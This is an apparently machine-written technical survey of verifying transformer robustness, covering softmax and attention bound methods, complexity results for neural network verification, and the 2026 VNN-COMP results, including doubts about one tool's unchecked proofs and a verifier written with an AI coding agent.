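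For example, take three tokens with coefficients 0, 1 and 2 and scores between −0.5 and 0.5. There are four candidates:

| Coefficients of the tokens with raised scores | Weighted sum |
|---|---|
| none | 1 |
| 0 | 0.636 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.733 |
| 0, 1 and 2 | 1 |

The exact minimum is 0.636. Each weight can range from 0.155 to 0.576, so a verifier that bounds the weights separately gets a lower bound of 0.155 + 2 × 0.155 = 0.466. Requiring the weights to sum to one raises this bound to 0.579, with weights of 0.576, 0.269 and 0.155. But no scores in the allowed ranges produce those weights, because the first weight reaches 0.576 only if both other scores are at their lowest, and then both other weights are 0.212.

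No sound method that uses only the coefficients and the score ranges can give a tighter bound, because some allowed scores reach the minimum. Rezazadeh and Davoodi built this calculation into a CROWN-style verifier and tested it on small image classifiers with one attention layer. In the table, radii are measured in the ℓ∞ norm, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The MNIST rows give the share of correctly classified images that each method certified, and the other rows give the certified share of all images.

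| Task | Radius | CROWN | With Vertex-Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0 or 1, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| MNIST, 0 or 1, 49 tokens | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| MNIST, ten digits, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| MNIST, ten digits, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.01 | 45.6% | 48.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.02 | 5.6% | 14.0% |
| CIFAR-10 in grey | 0.005 | 12.6% | 15.0% |
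| CIFAR-10 in grey | 0.01 | 0.4% | 2.6% |

The networks for CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing in ten classes, had a complete transformer block except for normalization. For these networks, the verifier used the tighter of its own bound and CROWN's for each rival class.

The improvement is large when the network only distinguishes 0 from 1. With ten digits, the method still fails on 87% of correctly classified images at a radius of 0.02 and on almost 99% at 0.03. The networks were weak, with accuracies of 87.5% on ten digits, 70.8% on Fashion-MNIST and 34.6% on CIFAR-10.

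Besides a tighter softmax bound, adversarial training can probably raise these rates. At almost the same radius, the tangent-plane method from 2023 certified 41% to 81% of images in its three ten-digit networks, which were adversarially trained. This training probably made the networks much easier to certify, but their designs also differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

Bounding the softmax step exactly still leaves most of the looseness. In a small test with a single row of attention, the final bound was 0.205 below the true minimum, and 0.157 of that gap came from bounding the tokens' values separately from their scores.

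### Where a head attends and what it reads

Changing a token alters both its score and its value, but the methods above bound these separately. Suppose one token has a fixed score and value of 0, and another has score x and value 1 − x/2, with x between −1 and 1. The head's output is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}\left(1-\frac{x}{2}\right),$$

which never exceeds 0.5. The second token's weight can be as high as 0.731 and its value as high as 1.5, so a verifier that separates them gets an upper bound of 1.10. Vertex-Softmax gives the same number, because it too takes the highest value as given. The two extremes occur at opposite ends of the range of x, so no input combines them.

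*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) keeps the two connected by treating the changes to the tokens, the attention weights and all their pairwise products as unknowns in one optimization problem. The scores and the head's output are then linear in these unknowns. The method arranges the unknowns in a matrix and requires it to be positive semidefinite (to have no negative eigenvalues), because requiring each product to equal its two factors multiplied together would make the problem too hard.

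This limits how far a product can differ from its factors, just as the covariance of two random quantities can't exceed the product of their standard deviations. For a weight and the change in its token's value, the limit is half the width of the weight's range times the largest change in the value. The width and the change both shrink with the attacker's radius, so the limit shrinks with the square of the radius.

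For the softmax, the method constrains each weight to be at least the exponential of its logarithm, which a standard solver can handle exactly. It bounds the weight from above with a straight line between the ends of the range, and the error of that line also shrinks with the square of the radius. In the two-token example, Ataei's error formula guarantees a bound of at most 0.70, compared with 1.10 when weights and values are treated separately.

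The main theorem limits the total error to a constant times the square of the radius when the radius is small. The output moves roughly in proportion to the radius, so as the radius shrinks, the error becomes negligible relative to that movement. Using separate ranges for scores and values doesn't guarantee this, because halving the radius may only halve the error. Ataei gives an example where the new method's error shrinks no faster than the square of the radius, so this rate is the best possible for the method.

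Ataei tested the method on all 144 attention heads of the smallest GPT-2, using five short texts. The attacker could move the normalized vector of every token by a fixed percentage of its length. The goal was to bound how far the head's output could move in one direction. The table gives the median error of each bound for heads reading five tokens, as a percentage of the range over which the output actually moves. α-CROWN is a version of CROWN that tunes the slopes of its lines.

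| Querying token | Radius | CROWN | α-CROWN | Ataei |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fixed | 0.2% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| fixed | 1% | 11% | 9% | 2.2% |
| fixed | 2% | 26% | 20% | 4.8% |
| may change | 0.1% | 8% | 7% | 0.9% |
| may change | 0.2% | 19% | 16% | 1.9% |
| may change | 1% | 217% | 172% | 9.8% |

When the querying token is fixed, the worst case can be calculated exactly, so these errors are exact. Otherwise, the errors are measured against the strongest attack found, and the true errors may be smaller. Ataei's bound was tighter than CROWN's and α-CROWN's in all 5,760 comparisons.

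The measured errors grew as the theorem predicts. With a fixed querying token, doubling the radius multiplied the error by about four. CROWN's error grew at about the same rate, so it stayed roughly four to five times as large, but that rate is not proven for CROWN. When the querying token could also change, the median ratio between the two errors rose from 8 at a radius of 0.1% to 22 at 1%.

Tuning CROWN's slopes for up to 500 steps hardly changed the comparison. Ataei explains this with a lower limit on the error of any method that bounds operations one at a time. If an attacker can move a vector of d entries by a distance of at most ρ, the squares of the individual changes add up to at most ρ². A method that bounds each square separately has to allow for almost ρ² in every entry, which is about d times too much in total. This happens with the variance inside layer normalization, where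 the bound for the smallest GPT-2 is 767 times too large whatever slopes are used. The result also fits BuFFeT's near-zero gain from tuning on one-block models, though tuning clearly helped in deeper ones.

Ataei's method certifies only single heads in GPT-2. It can't show that the model's next word stays the same, because a change to the text also passes through the other heads, the feed-forward layers and the layer normalizations. Extending the method across layers would be worthwhile, since bounding each operation separately gives such loose bounds there. The theory predicted that separate bounds would overestimate the error of a linear approximation to a GPT-2 block's response by a median factor of 140. CROWN's actual bounds were even higher at the radii where the theory applied best.

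The certified changes are also small. At a radius of 1%, the upper limit on some token's attention weight was typically about 14 times the lower limit. The method came within 10% of the output's range in all cases at a radius of 0.2%, but in only 37% of cases at 1%.

Time is another limit. When the querying token could change, the median case took 22 seconds for five tokens and 382 seconds for thirteen, while CROWN took 0.02 seconds or less for five. The solver's bounds can also be unsound. In a preliminary test, 230 of 60,154 problems had a bound below a value that the head could reach, so Ataei computes a corrected bound that remains valid even if the solver's answer is slightly wrong.

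### Splitting the problem into cases

When the bounds are still too loose, a verifier can split a range in two and bound each part. GenBaB, from *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, does this for any operation that bound propagation can handle, including products and smooth activations. Unlike a ReLU, which can be split at zero, these operations have no obvious splitting point, so GenBaB computes good points in advance and looks them up. To choose which operation to split, it quickly estimates how much each split would improve the final bound.

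The choice of where to split matters because attention has so many possible places to do it. A head with 196 tokens and 64-dimensional queries computes about 2.5 million query–key products, and each split can double the number of cases.

In Rezazadeh and Davoodi's tests, splitting was slow even on tiny attention blocks, and a tighter bound certified more problems without it. They gave α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines bound propagation with branch and bound, ten minutes per problem on blocks with four tokens. It certified 50% and 29% of the problems in two settings with 24 problems each, and left most of the others undecided. Vertex-Softmax, which used the tighter bound and no splitting, certified 62.5% and 50% in about 0.04 seconds per problem.

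Splitting works better when the bounds are already tight. For GPT-2 heads at a radius of 1%, Ataei split the ranges of individual scores, using 24 optimization problems per head. This reduced the median gap between the bound and the best attack from 8.7% to 2.0% of the output's range. The choice of which score to split also mattered. On 72 of the heads, splitting the score with the most slack left a gap of 2.9%, while splitting the score predicted to lower the final bound most left 1.3%. A score can have a lot of slack but little effect on the bound, for example when its token's value is too low to raise the output.

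## Is verifying a transformer harder in principle?

For inputs of a fixed size, exact verification is NP-hard even for a ReLU network with a single layer, which convolutional networks, recurrent networks and transformers can all contain. When inputs can have any length, a finite-precision transformer can be much harder to verify than a recurrent network of the same size, at least with an idealized kind of attention. These worst-case results limit what one method can do for every network, but they don't limit what it can prove about a particular one.

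### A logic formula inside a ReLU network

A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. It is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is both in NP and NP-hard. The standard example of an NP-complete problem is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a list of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃" can each be set to true or false so that every clause is true.

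In 2017, Katz and colleagues argued that an equally hard problem is deciding whether a ReLU network has an input within given limits that produces an output within given limits. Searching for an adversarial example is a problem of this kind. To see why it is NP-hard, give a network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable of a 3-SAT formula. For the clause above, the network computes

$$1-\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1-x_1-x_2-(1-x_3)\big),$$

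which is 0 if all three parts of the clause are false and 1 if at least one is true. That isn't enough, because setting every input to ½ would satisfy every clause. So for each input the network also adds |xᵢ − ½| − ½, which takes two ReLUs. This term is 0 when the input is exactly 0 or 1 and negative in between.

If the formula has m clauses, each containing three different variables, the total can reach m when the formula has a solution and cannot exceed m − 1 when it doesn't. We can therefore solve 3-SAT by checking whether the total can exceed m − ½ when each input may move by up to ½ from the centre, which is an ordinary ℓ∞ robustness problem.

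The other half of the proof, that the problem is in NP, had a gap. Guessing an input and running the network on it is not enough, because the input consists of real numbers, which may need any number of digits. Sälzer and Lange's *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) supplies the missing limit on the number of digits, for every piecewise linear activation. For ReLU networks, such a limit exists because guessing which ReLUs are on, instead of guessing the input, leaves a set of linear inequalities, and if these have a solution, they have one with a manageable number of digits. Their earlier paper, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), had already proved that one layer is enough for NP-hardness.

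The fully connected layers at the end of VGG are networks of this kind. A recurrent network with ReLUs, run for a fixed number of steps, is a deep ReLU network with repeated weights. When a transformer reads a single token, that token gets an attention weight of 1, so attention becomes linear and only the feed-forward layers matter. Verifying any of the three architectures is therefore at least as hard as verifying networks of this kind.

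Membership in NP is less clear for transformers in exact arithmetic, because softmax produces exponentials and the argument from linear inequalities fails. But on a real computer every number has a fixed number of bits, so guessing the input's bits and running the network shows membership in NP for all three architectures.

### Inputs of any length

A recurrent network can read a sequence of any length, and in the 1990s Siegelmann and Sontag proved that one with unlimited precision can simulate any computer program. Its state can hold a stack of bits as a single fraction q in base 4, with the digit 1 standing for a 0 and the digit 3 for a 1. A stack with 1 on top of 0 is stored as 3/4 + 1/16 = 0.8125. Computing 4q − 2 and clipping the result to between 0 and 1 gives the top bit, here 1. Subtracting the top digit from 4q removes it and leaves 0.25, a stack that holds only the 0. Two such stacks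 can serve as a computer's memory. Whether such a network ever produces a given output is therefore undecidable, because an algorithm that could always answer that question could also determine whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which no algorithm can do.

Every stored bit adds two binary digits to the fraction, so the construction fails in fixed precision. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) point out in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* that if each of D state entries has k bits, the network has at most 2^(kD) states. It is therefore a finite automaton, and verification is decidable. With 32 entries of 8 bits each, the limit is about 10⁷⁷ states. A search doesn't have to list them all and needs only polynomial memory, though it may take exponential time.

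A transformer encoder reads a whole input and gives one answer. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied the problem of deciding whether any input makes an encoder output 1. Many verification tasks reduce to this problem. For example, to verify that a model accepts only messages in which a valid value follows every key, one checks whether it accepts any message that breaks this rule.

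They proved the problem undecidable for hardmax attention, which splits all the weight equally among the highest-scoring tokens. The proof uses a puzzle about filling a triangle with tiles, one in the first row, two in the second and so on, under rules about which tiles may be neighbours. The first and last tiles are given, but the number of rows is not, and no algorithm can decide for every set of rules whether a solution exists. The encoder's input lists the tiles row by row. Its first two layers compute each tile's row and column. In the third, separate heads retrieve the previous tile, the next tile and the tile in the same column of the next row, and a feed-forward network checks them against the rules. A fourth layer combines the results. The problem stays undecidable even if the number of bits used to represent each number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, because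 the encoder only has to handle numbers about as large as the positions themselves.

Limiting the input to n tokens makes the problem decidable for any kind of attention that a computer can run. With hardmax attention, the problem is NP-complete if its size is measured by n itself, and NEXPTIME-complete if its size is measured by the number of digits needed to write n. NEXPTIME-complete means that even checking a guess may take time exponential in the problem's size. A limit of a million tokens takes only 20 binary digits to write, so the same task looks much harder by the second measure.

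Fixed precision also makes the problem decidable, with either softmax or hardmax. Sälzer and colleagues left open whether their undecidability and hardness results extend to softmax. Bergsträßer and colleagues report that a 2026 paper by Sälzer and others answered part of this question by proving undecidability for softmax with finite but unbounded precision.

Their own result is about transformers with unique hard attention, where each head puts all its weight on one token and breaks ties by taking either the leftmost or the rightmost. A mask can restrict a head to earlier tokens. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts any input is EXPSPACE-complete, so it takes exponential memory in the worst case. Deciding whether two of them accept the same inputs also takes exponential memory in the worst case. Both results hold in fixed precision.

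The proof relies on counting. To check a list numbered 0000, 0001 and so on up to 1111, the transformer retrieves the nearest earlier entry for each entry and tests whether the number has gone up by one. When several such lists follow one another, it can also retrieve the most recent earlier entry with the same number. Such checks let a transformer of size polynomial in n accept only inputs with at least 2^(2ⁿ) tokens, which is about 10¹⁹ tokens for n = 6. A finite automaton that accepts any input at all accepts one no longer than its number of states, so a recurrent network that accepts the same inputs as the transformer has to be exponentially larger.

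| Network | Precision | Deciding whether any input gives a chosen output |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | unbounded | undecidable |
| Recurrent | fixed | decidable in polynomial memory |
| Transformer, hardmax | unbounded or logarithmic | undecidable |
| Transformer, softmax | unbounded | undecidable |
| Transformer, softmax or hardmax, periodic positions | fixed | in NEXPTIME |
| Transformer, hardmax, arbitrary positions | fixed | decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |
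| Transformer, unique hard attention with masks | fixed | EXPSPACE-complete |

In fixed precision, transformers are harder to verify than recurrent networks of the same size, although they recognize fewer patterns. A fixed-precision recurrent network can recognize every pattern that a finite automaton can, but a fixed-precision transformer can't recognize, for example, the strings made of an even number of a's. The transformer can be harder to verify because it can express a complicated condition with few parameters. Converting it into a recurrent network wouldn't help, because that network could be exponentially larger.

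The last row also applies to unique hard attention, an idealized form that may be more powerful than real attention. Unique hard attention can retrieve the nearest match however long the input is. Fixed-precision softmax loses small weights when it averages over very many tokens, so any accepted input beyond a certain length contains a stretch that can be cut without changing the output. Even with unique hard attention, the problem drops back to nondeterministic exponential time if heads look only at earlier tokens and break ties by taking the leftmost token instead of the rightmost. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave the succinctness of fixed-precision softmax transformers for future work.

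### Where the hardness lies in one attention head

Verification can be hard even when the input length is fixed. Ataei considered a single attention head with ordinary softmax and exact real numbers, and proved that finding its largest possible output is NP-hard with only two tokens, one of which is the querying token. Each coordinate of both tokens may vary within its own interval, while the values stay fixed.

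The score in this construction has the form uᵀQu′, where u and u′ hold the coordinates of the two tokens and Q comes from the head's weights. Take two coordinates each, all between −1 and 1, and the score

$$u_1u_1' + u_1u_2' + u_2u_1' - u_2u_2'.$$

The four terms multiply to −1 for any choice of signs, so at least one of them is negative. They therefore can't all equal 1, which would give a score of 4, and the maximum is 2. The best sign for each coordinate of the query depends on the key, and vice versa. With 64 coordinates in each token, there are 2¹²⁸ combinations of signs. Ataei builds Q from the edges of a graph so that the highest score determines the graph's maximum cut, the largest number of edges that can run between two groups of vertices. Finding that number is NP-hard.

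Softmax adds nothing to this difficulty. With two tokens and fixed values, the output rises with the score, so maximizing the score maximizes the output. If the range of each score is already known, a verifier can find the worst case by sorting, as in Vertex-Softmax. The hard part is determining which scores the tokens can produce together.

Approximating the answer is also hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can bound the output to within 1/200 of its range for every such head whose score varies over an interval between 1.12 and 2 units long. A change of that size is not unusual. If the difference between two scores rises from −0.56 to 0.56, the first token's weight rises from 36% to 64%.

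However, the theorem doesn't rule out a fast method whose error is always below 1% of the range, and the bounds on GPT-2 heads in the previous section were often much looser than that. Those tests also let each token move within a ball instead of a box, and neither hardness theorem covers balls. For two tokens in balls centred on zero, with fixed values, the highest score follows from the largest factor by which Q can stretch a vector, which is easy to compute. Ataei leaves open the cases with more keys or varying values.

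The difficulty disappears if the querying token is fixed. Each score then depends on one token only. To test whether the output can exceed some number λ, write sⱼ for the score of token j and hⱼ for its value in the direction of interest, and use

$$\frac{\sum_j e^{s_j}h_j}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}>\lambda \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \sum_j e^{s_j}(h_j-\lambda)>0.$$

The right-hand side is a sum with one term per token, so a verifier can maximize each term separately. It then searches for the λ at which the largest possible sum is zero, and that λ is the worst case.

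In the two-token example from the previous section, one token has score 0 and value 0, and the other has score x and value 1 − x/2, with x between −1 and 1.

| λ | Fixed token's term | Largest term of the other token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.61, at x = 0.2 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.50, at x = 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.41, at x = −0.2 | −0.19 |

The sum is zero at λ = 0.5, so 0.5 is the maximum. The method also returns the tokens that produce the maximum, so it is an exact attack as well as an exact proof. It works for boxes and ellipsoids, and its running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens.

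Lists of substitutions are just as manageable, even for the earlier 20-word sentence with 10¹⁹ versions. A verifier can solve the fixed-query problem separately for each of the querying word's nine versions (the original and eight substitutes). This works for a head that reads the words directly. In the next block, each token depends on a combination of substitutions, so it no longer has a short list of possible versions.

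### What worst-case hardness means for trained networks

If P ≠ NP, no verifier can be sound, complete and fast on every network. For unbounded inputs, verification is undecidable, so no automatic method can be both sound and complete, but Sälzer and colleagues note that incomplete methods remain possible.

NP-hardness affects attackers too, since finding an adversarial example is the problem that encodes 3-SAT. But an attacker needs only one adversarial example, which is short and easy to check, while a verifier has no known form of proof that is short for every robust network. If one existed, NP would equal coNP (the class of problems whose "no" answers are easy to check), which most researchers doubt.

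These proofs don't show that any particular trained network is hard to verify. The networks they use encode formulas, graphs and tiling puzzles, and training on photographs or text may never produce anything like them. Similarly, practical solvers handle many large 3-SAT formulas even though 3-SAT is NP-hard. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that P ≠ NP is compatible with solvers that work well on the problems people care about.

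How hard a trained transformer is to verify depends largely on whether training produces the enormous counters in Bergsträßer and colleagues' proof. They describe the evidence as mixed and suggest looking for classes of transformers that can't encode such counters and might be easier to verify.

Complexity also does not explain every loose bound. Ataei's certificates were tighter than CROWN's on the same GPT-2 heads, which means that much of CROWN's error came from its method.

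### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-hardness doesn't determine how slow an exact verifier has to be, so researchers often assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0. The encoding at the start of this section turns a formula with n variables and m clauses into a network with only 2n + m ReLUs. Under ETH, exact verification would therefore take time exponential in the number of ReLUs.

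In October 2026, algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted ETH. Fortnow explains the OpenAI result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a polynomial factor, the new running time is

$$2^{O\left(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)},$$

whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than n. Every lower bound that assumed ETH loses its support, including the one for ReLU networks, though Fortnow points out that such bounds may still be true.

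Most of them need little change. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, return to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990 and which the new algorithms don't contradict. If the hypothesis holds, their framework, applied to the encoding above, rules out verifying every network with N ReLUs in time 2^(N^0.99), or 2^(N^c) for any other fixed c below 1. For N = 10,000, an exponent of N^0.99 is about 9,100 instead of 10,000.

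The new algorithms also don't give anyone a faster verifier. They speed up 3-SAT and its close relatives, but not NP problems in general, because translating most other problems into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Translating a network's arithmetic would probably add too many as well, since the formula would have to represent the bits of every weighted sum. Even for 3-SAT, the gain is theoretical. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that one family of these algorithms gains nothing below about 2^6000 variables. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version will ever beat the method that practical solvers already use.

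The NP-hardness results show that a polynomial-time verifier would solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, which would mean P = NP. They don't depend on ETH, and the new algorithms are still far slower than polynomial. Whether P equals NP remained open in December 2026. The undecidability and EXPSPACE results don't depend on any unproven assumption, and the EXPSPACE result rules out a polynomial-time method even if P = NP.

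## How large a transformer can be verified today?

Current tools can prove that some vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters are robust when an attacker may change every pixel slightly, though not on every image. They can do the same for convolutional networks with several million parameters. ViT-B, by comparison, has 86 million. These results come from the 2026 edition of VNN-COMP, the annual verification contest, in which Ladner and colleagues ran 13 tools on machines of equal cost. The gap between the two architectures can't be attributed entirely to attention, because the networks also differ in their training and in how people chose the test problems.

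### Two small vision transformers

The contest's ViT benchmark dates from 2023 and comes from the team behind α,β-CROWN. It has two networks, with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 | 3 |
| Attention heads | 3 | 3 |
| Patches per image | 4 (16×16 pixels each) | 16 (8×8 pixels each) |
| Adversarial training radius | 2/255 | 1/255 |
| Weight of interval bounds in training | 0 | 0.01 |
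| Accuracy on unaltered images | 59.8% | 62.2% |

The designers kept the networks shallow and narrow because they expected larger ones to be too hard to verify. They also replaced layer normalization with batch normalization, which is linear once the network is trained. An attention head computes about 256 scores for 16 patches, compared with about 38,000 for the 196 patches of a standard ViT.

In each problem, a tool has 100 seconds to prove that a network's classification of one CIFAR-10 image stays the same under any ℓ∞ change of up to 1/255. The designers discarded every image for which an attack with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts found an adversarial example, and every image that a basic CROWN-style method could already prove safe. They then drew 100 of the remaining images at random for each network. No tool found a counterexample for any of the 200 problems.

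| Tool | Properties reported as proved |
|---|---|
| ACT | 200 |
| α,β-CROWN | 123 |
| Vibecheck | 111 |
| PyRAT | 70 |
| NeuralSAT | 63 |
| n2v | 20 |

### Are ACT's 200 proofs sound?

ACT, from the University of New South Wales, reported a proof for every problem, in 0.8 to 1.5 seconds each. Up to 77 of those proofs have no support from any other tool. If they are all valid, ACT has largely solved the benchmark, and its designers should move on to much larger transformers.

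There are reasons to doubt ACT's result. ACT's running time hardly varied between problems, whereas α,β-CROWN needed under two seconds for some and over a minute for others, and ran out of time on 77. This suggests that ACT computed its bounds in a single pass, without splitting hard problems into cases. But the benchmark's designers had already removed the images that a single CROWN-style pass can handle, so ACT's bounds would have to be far tighter than CROWN's. They don't appear to be that tight on convolutional networks. ACT proved 35 properties of the CIFAR-100 networks described below, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. ACT also entered the TinyImageNet and VGG-16 benchmarks but solved no problems in either.

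The benchmark can't show whether ACT's proofs are valid. Its designers removed the images with known adversarial examples, so a program that answered "proved" every time would also have scored 200 out of 200. They warn that this version may not expose unsound verifiers. Because the networks may really be robust on these images, ACT's answers could all be true even if its proofs are invalid.

ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. Seven came from a set of 72 problems in which 64 properties hold and eight don't. ACT correctly proved all 64 and found one counterexample, so all seven errors were on false properties. Each error was either a false claim of proof or an invalid counterexample, but the published totals don't distinguish the two. ACT does include a check that runs the network on sample inputs and compares the outputs with its bounds. This can catch an unsound bound, but only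 if a sampled output falls outside it.

Running ACT on the discarded images that have adversarial examples would test whether it is sound, because a sound tool can't prove robustness for any of them. Ladner and colleagues don't comment on the result and report no such test, so 123 of 200 is the safer figure for what tools can prove about these networks.

The contest's scores are also weak evidence of what can be verified, because the contest accepts a claimed proof unless some tool produces a valid counterexample. One entrant, SobolBox, earned full marks on two benchmarks even though it relies on sampling and its developer calls its proofs "high-confidence but unsound".

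### A verifier written by an AI model

Vibecheck came second in both tracks of the contest. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines known techniques, including zonotopes, CROWN-style bounds with tuned slopes, and integer programming. It also uses a fast branch-and-bound solver that may be new.

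In the main track, Vibecheck scored 2,278.6 of a possible 2,400 points, and α,β-CROWN, which many researchers have developed over several years, scored 2,344.0. Vibecheck settled 3,108 of the 3,373 problems, and α,β-CROWN settled 3,164. Vibecheck had no wrong answers, and α,β-CROWN had one. Bak also helps organize the contest and proposed or co-proposed three of its benchmarks, but Vibecheck did no better than α,β-CROWN on any of the three.

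A clean record over about 3,000 answers is good evidence that the program works. It is weaker evidence that every proof is sound because, as with ACT, a false proof loses points only if another tool finds the counterexample. The contest includes problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples, and Vibecheck found 39 of them without reporting any false proofs. But those problems use fully connected and convolutional networks, so they don't test how a tool handles attention.

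A better solution, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal, is to require every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. Then only the checker would need to be trustworthy, even if an AI model wrote the verifier and nobody had read its code. A checker can also be much simpler than a verifier. Some teams, including NeuralSAT's, have already built verifiers that produce proofs.

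### Convolutional networks in the same contest

The table shows how α,β-CROWN performed on the ViTs and on three benchmarks with convolutional networks. TinyImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes, and CIFAR-100 is a 100-class version of CIFAR-10.

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ViTs, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
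| Two ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| One ResNet, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN proved 76% of the properties it did not refute for the CIFAR-100 ResNets, 86% for the TinyImageNet ResNet, and 62% for the ViTs. It did better on the ResNets even though they are 30 to 55 times as large as the ViTs.

All three benchmarks exclude the images that a basic CROWN pass could prove, so these percentages are not certified accuracies. A network that is easy to verify loses most of its images to this filter, so two networks with the same score on the remaining images may differ widely in how many images a verifier can certify overall. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that runs an attack and then CROWN with and without tuned slopes, proved nothing on any of the three benchmarks. The proofs in the first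 three rows seem to need more than plain bound propagation, whatever the architecture.

VGG-16's perfect score is even less comparable. Its 18 problems range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. If one pixel changes, only a 3×3 window of positions in the first layer changes. Every ReLU outside that window has a fixed input, so the verifier doesn't have to approximate it. The affected area grows with each layer, but the ranges in it start out narrow. α,β-CROWN proved 15 of the 18 problems in 9 to 26 seconds each and needed about 18 minutes for each of the other three. The only other tool to prove any of those three was Vibecheck, which proved one. The benchmark shows that the tools can load and process a 138-million-parameter network, but it is poor evidence that they can certify such a network against a typical whole-image attack.

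Proofs can also be hard for convolutional networks. One benchmark has three convolutional traffic-sign classifiers with about 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters, most of which can only be +1 or −1. No tool proved any of the 45 properties, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples showing that at least 36 are false, so at most nine could have been proved.

### Certified training

Training is probably the most important difference between the networks. An ordinary or adversarially trained network has no reason to keep a verifier's bounds tight. Certified training gives it one by adding a provable bound to the loss. The strongest certified networks in the contest are CNN-7s, which are seven-layer convolutional networks, trained with a method called MTL-IBP. It minimizes a weighted average

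$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{interval}},$$

where the first loss comes from an attack and the second from interval bounds on the network's outputs. The attack may miss the worst change, so its loss is at most the true worst case. The interval loss is at least the true worst case, and usually far above it. An average of the two can therefore come closer to the truth than either does alone. A larger α makes the network easier to verify, but it usually costs accuracy, because the training then penalizes the network for looseness in the bounds as well as for real errors.

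Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed the benchmark, measured these networks' certified accuracies by running α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with up to 1,000 seconds per image.

| Data and radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide CNN-7 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
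| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide CNN-7 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide CNN-7 | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

A network's certified accuracy can't exceed its ordinary accuracy, which is at most 62.2% for the two ViTs. So even if a verifier proved every correctly classified image safe at a radius of 1/255, the ViTs' certified accuracy would still be below the 66.0% that the CNN-7 reaches at twice that radius.

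A transformer might still match the CNN-7. One of the ViTs was trained with no interval term in its loss, and the other with an interval term weighted at only 0.01. Both ViTs are also tiny. The contest has no pair of networks that would isolate the effect of attention. That would take a ViT and a CNN of the same size, trained with the same certified loss, with its weight tuned separately for each network, and checked by the same verifier on every test image.

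The table also shows that exact verification is becoming a bottleneck for convolutional networks. At 2/255, the wide CNN-7 has lower certified accuracy than the standard one, but the verifier left twice as many of its images undecided. The true robust accuracy is between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wide network and between 66.0% and 72.6% for the standard one, so the wide one may be more robust. Across all six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 images timed out. At 1,000 seconds each, these timeouts alone took about 35 days of computing time. Kaulen built a contest benchmark of 60 problems from these networks, weighted towards slow and unsolved ones, and α,β-CROWN settled 38 of them.

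### Why the number of free inputs matters more than the number of parameters

Some networks in the contest are hundreds of times larger than the two ViTs, and the tools verify them against every change the problem allows. One benchmark has fully connected networks with up to 67 million parameters, and five tools solved all of its 32 problems. Another has image generators with 0.5 to 68 million parameters, some convolutional and some built as vision transformers. Each network takes a distance and generates a picture of a car that far ahead, and a second part estimates the distance from the picture. The tool has to check whether the two distances roughly agree. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each settled 20 of the benchmark's 21 problems, proving eight properties and refuting twelve.

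These problems are manageable because few inputs vary, only two in the fully connected networks and five in the generators. A verifier can therefore split the input ranges. Cutting each of five ranges into ten pieces gives 100,000 small problems, which a graphics processor can handle in large batches. Each range is then a tenth as wide, and the slack in the first layer's query–key products falls to about a hundredth, because the slack in a product shrinks with the ranges of both factors. This makes splitting the inputs especially effective for attention. On a CIFAR-10 image, however, all 3,072 colour values vary, and even halving each range gives 2³⁰⁷² cases.

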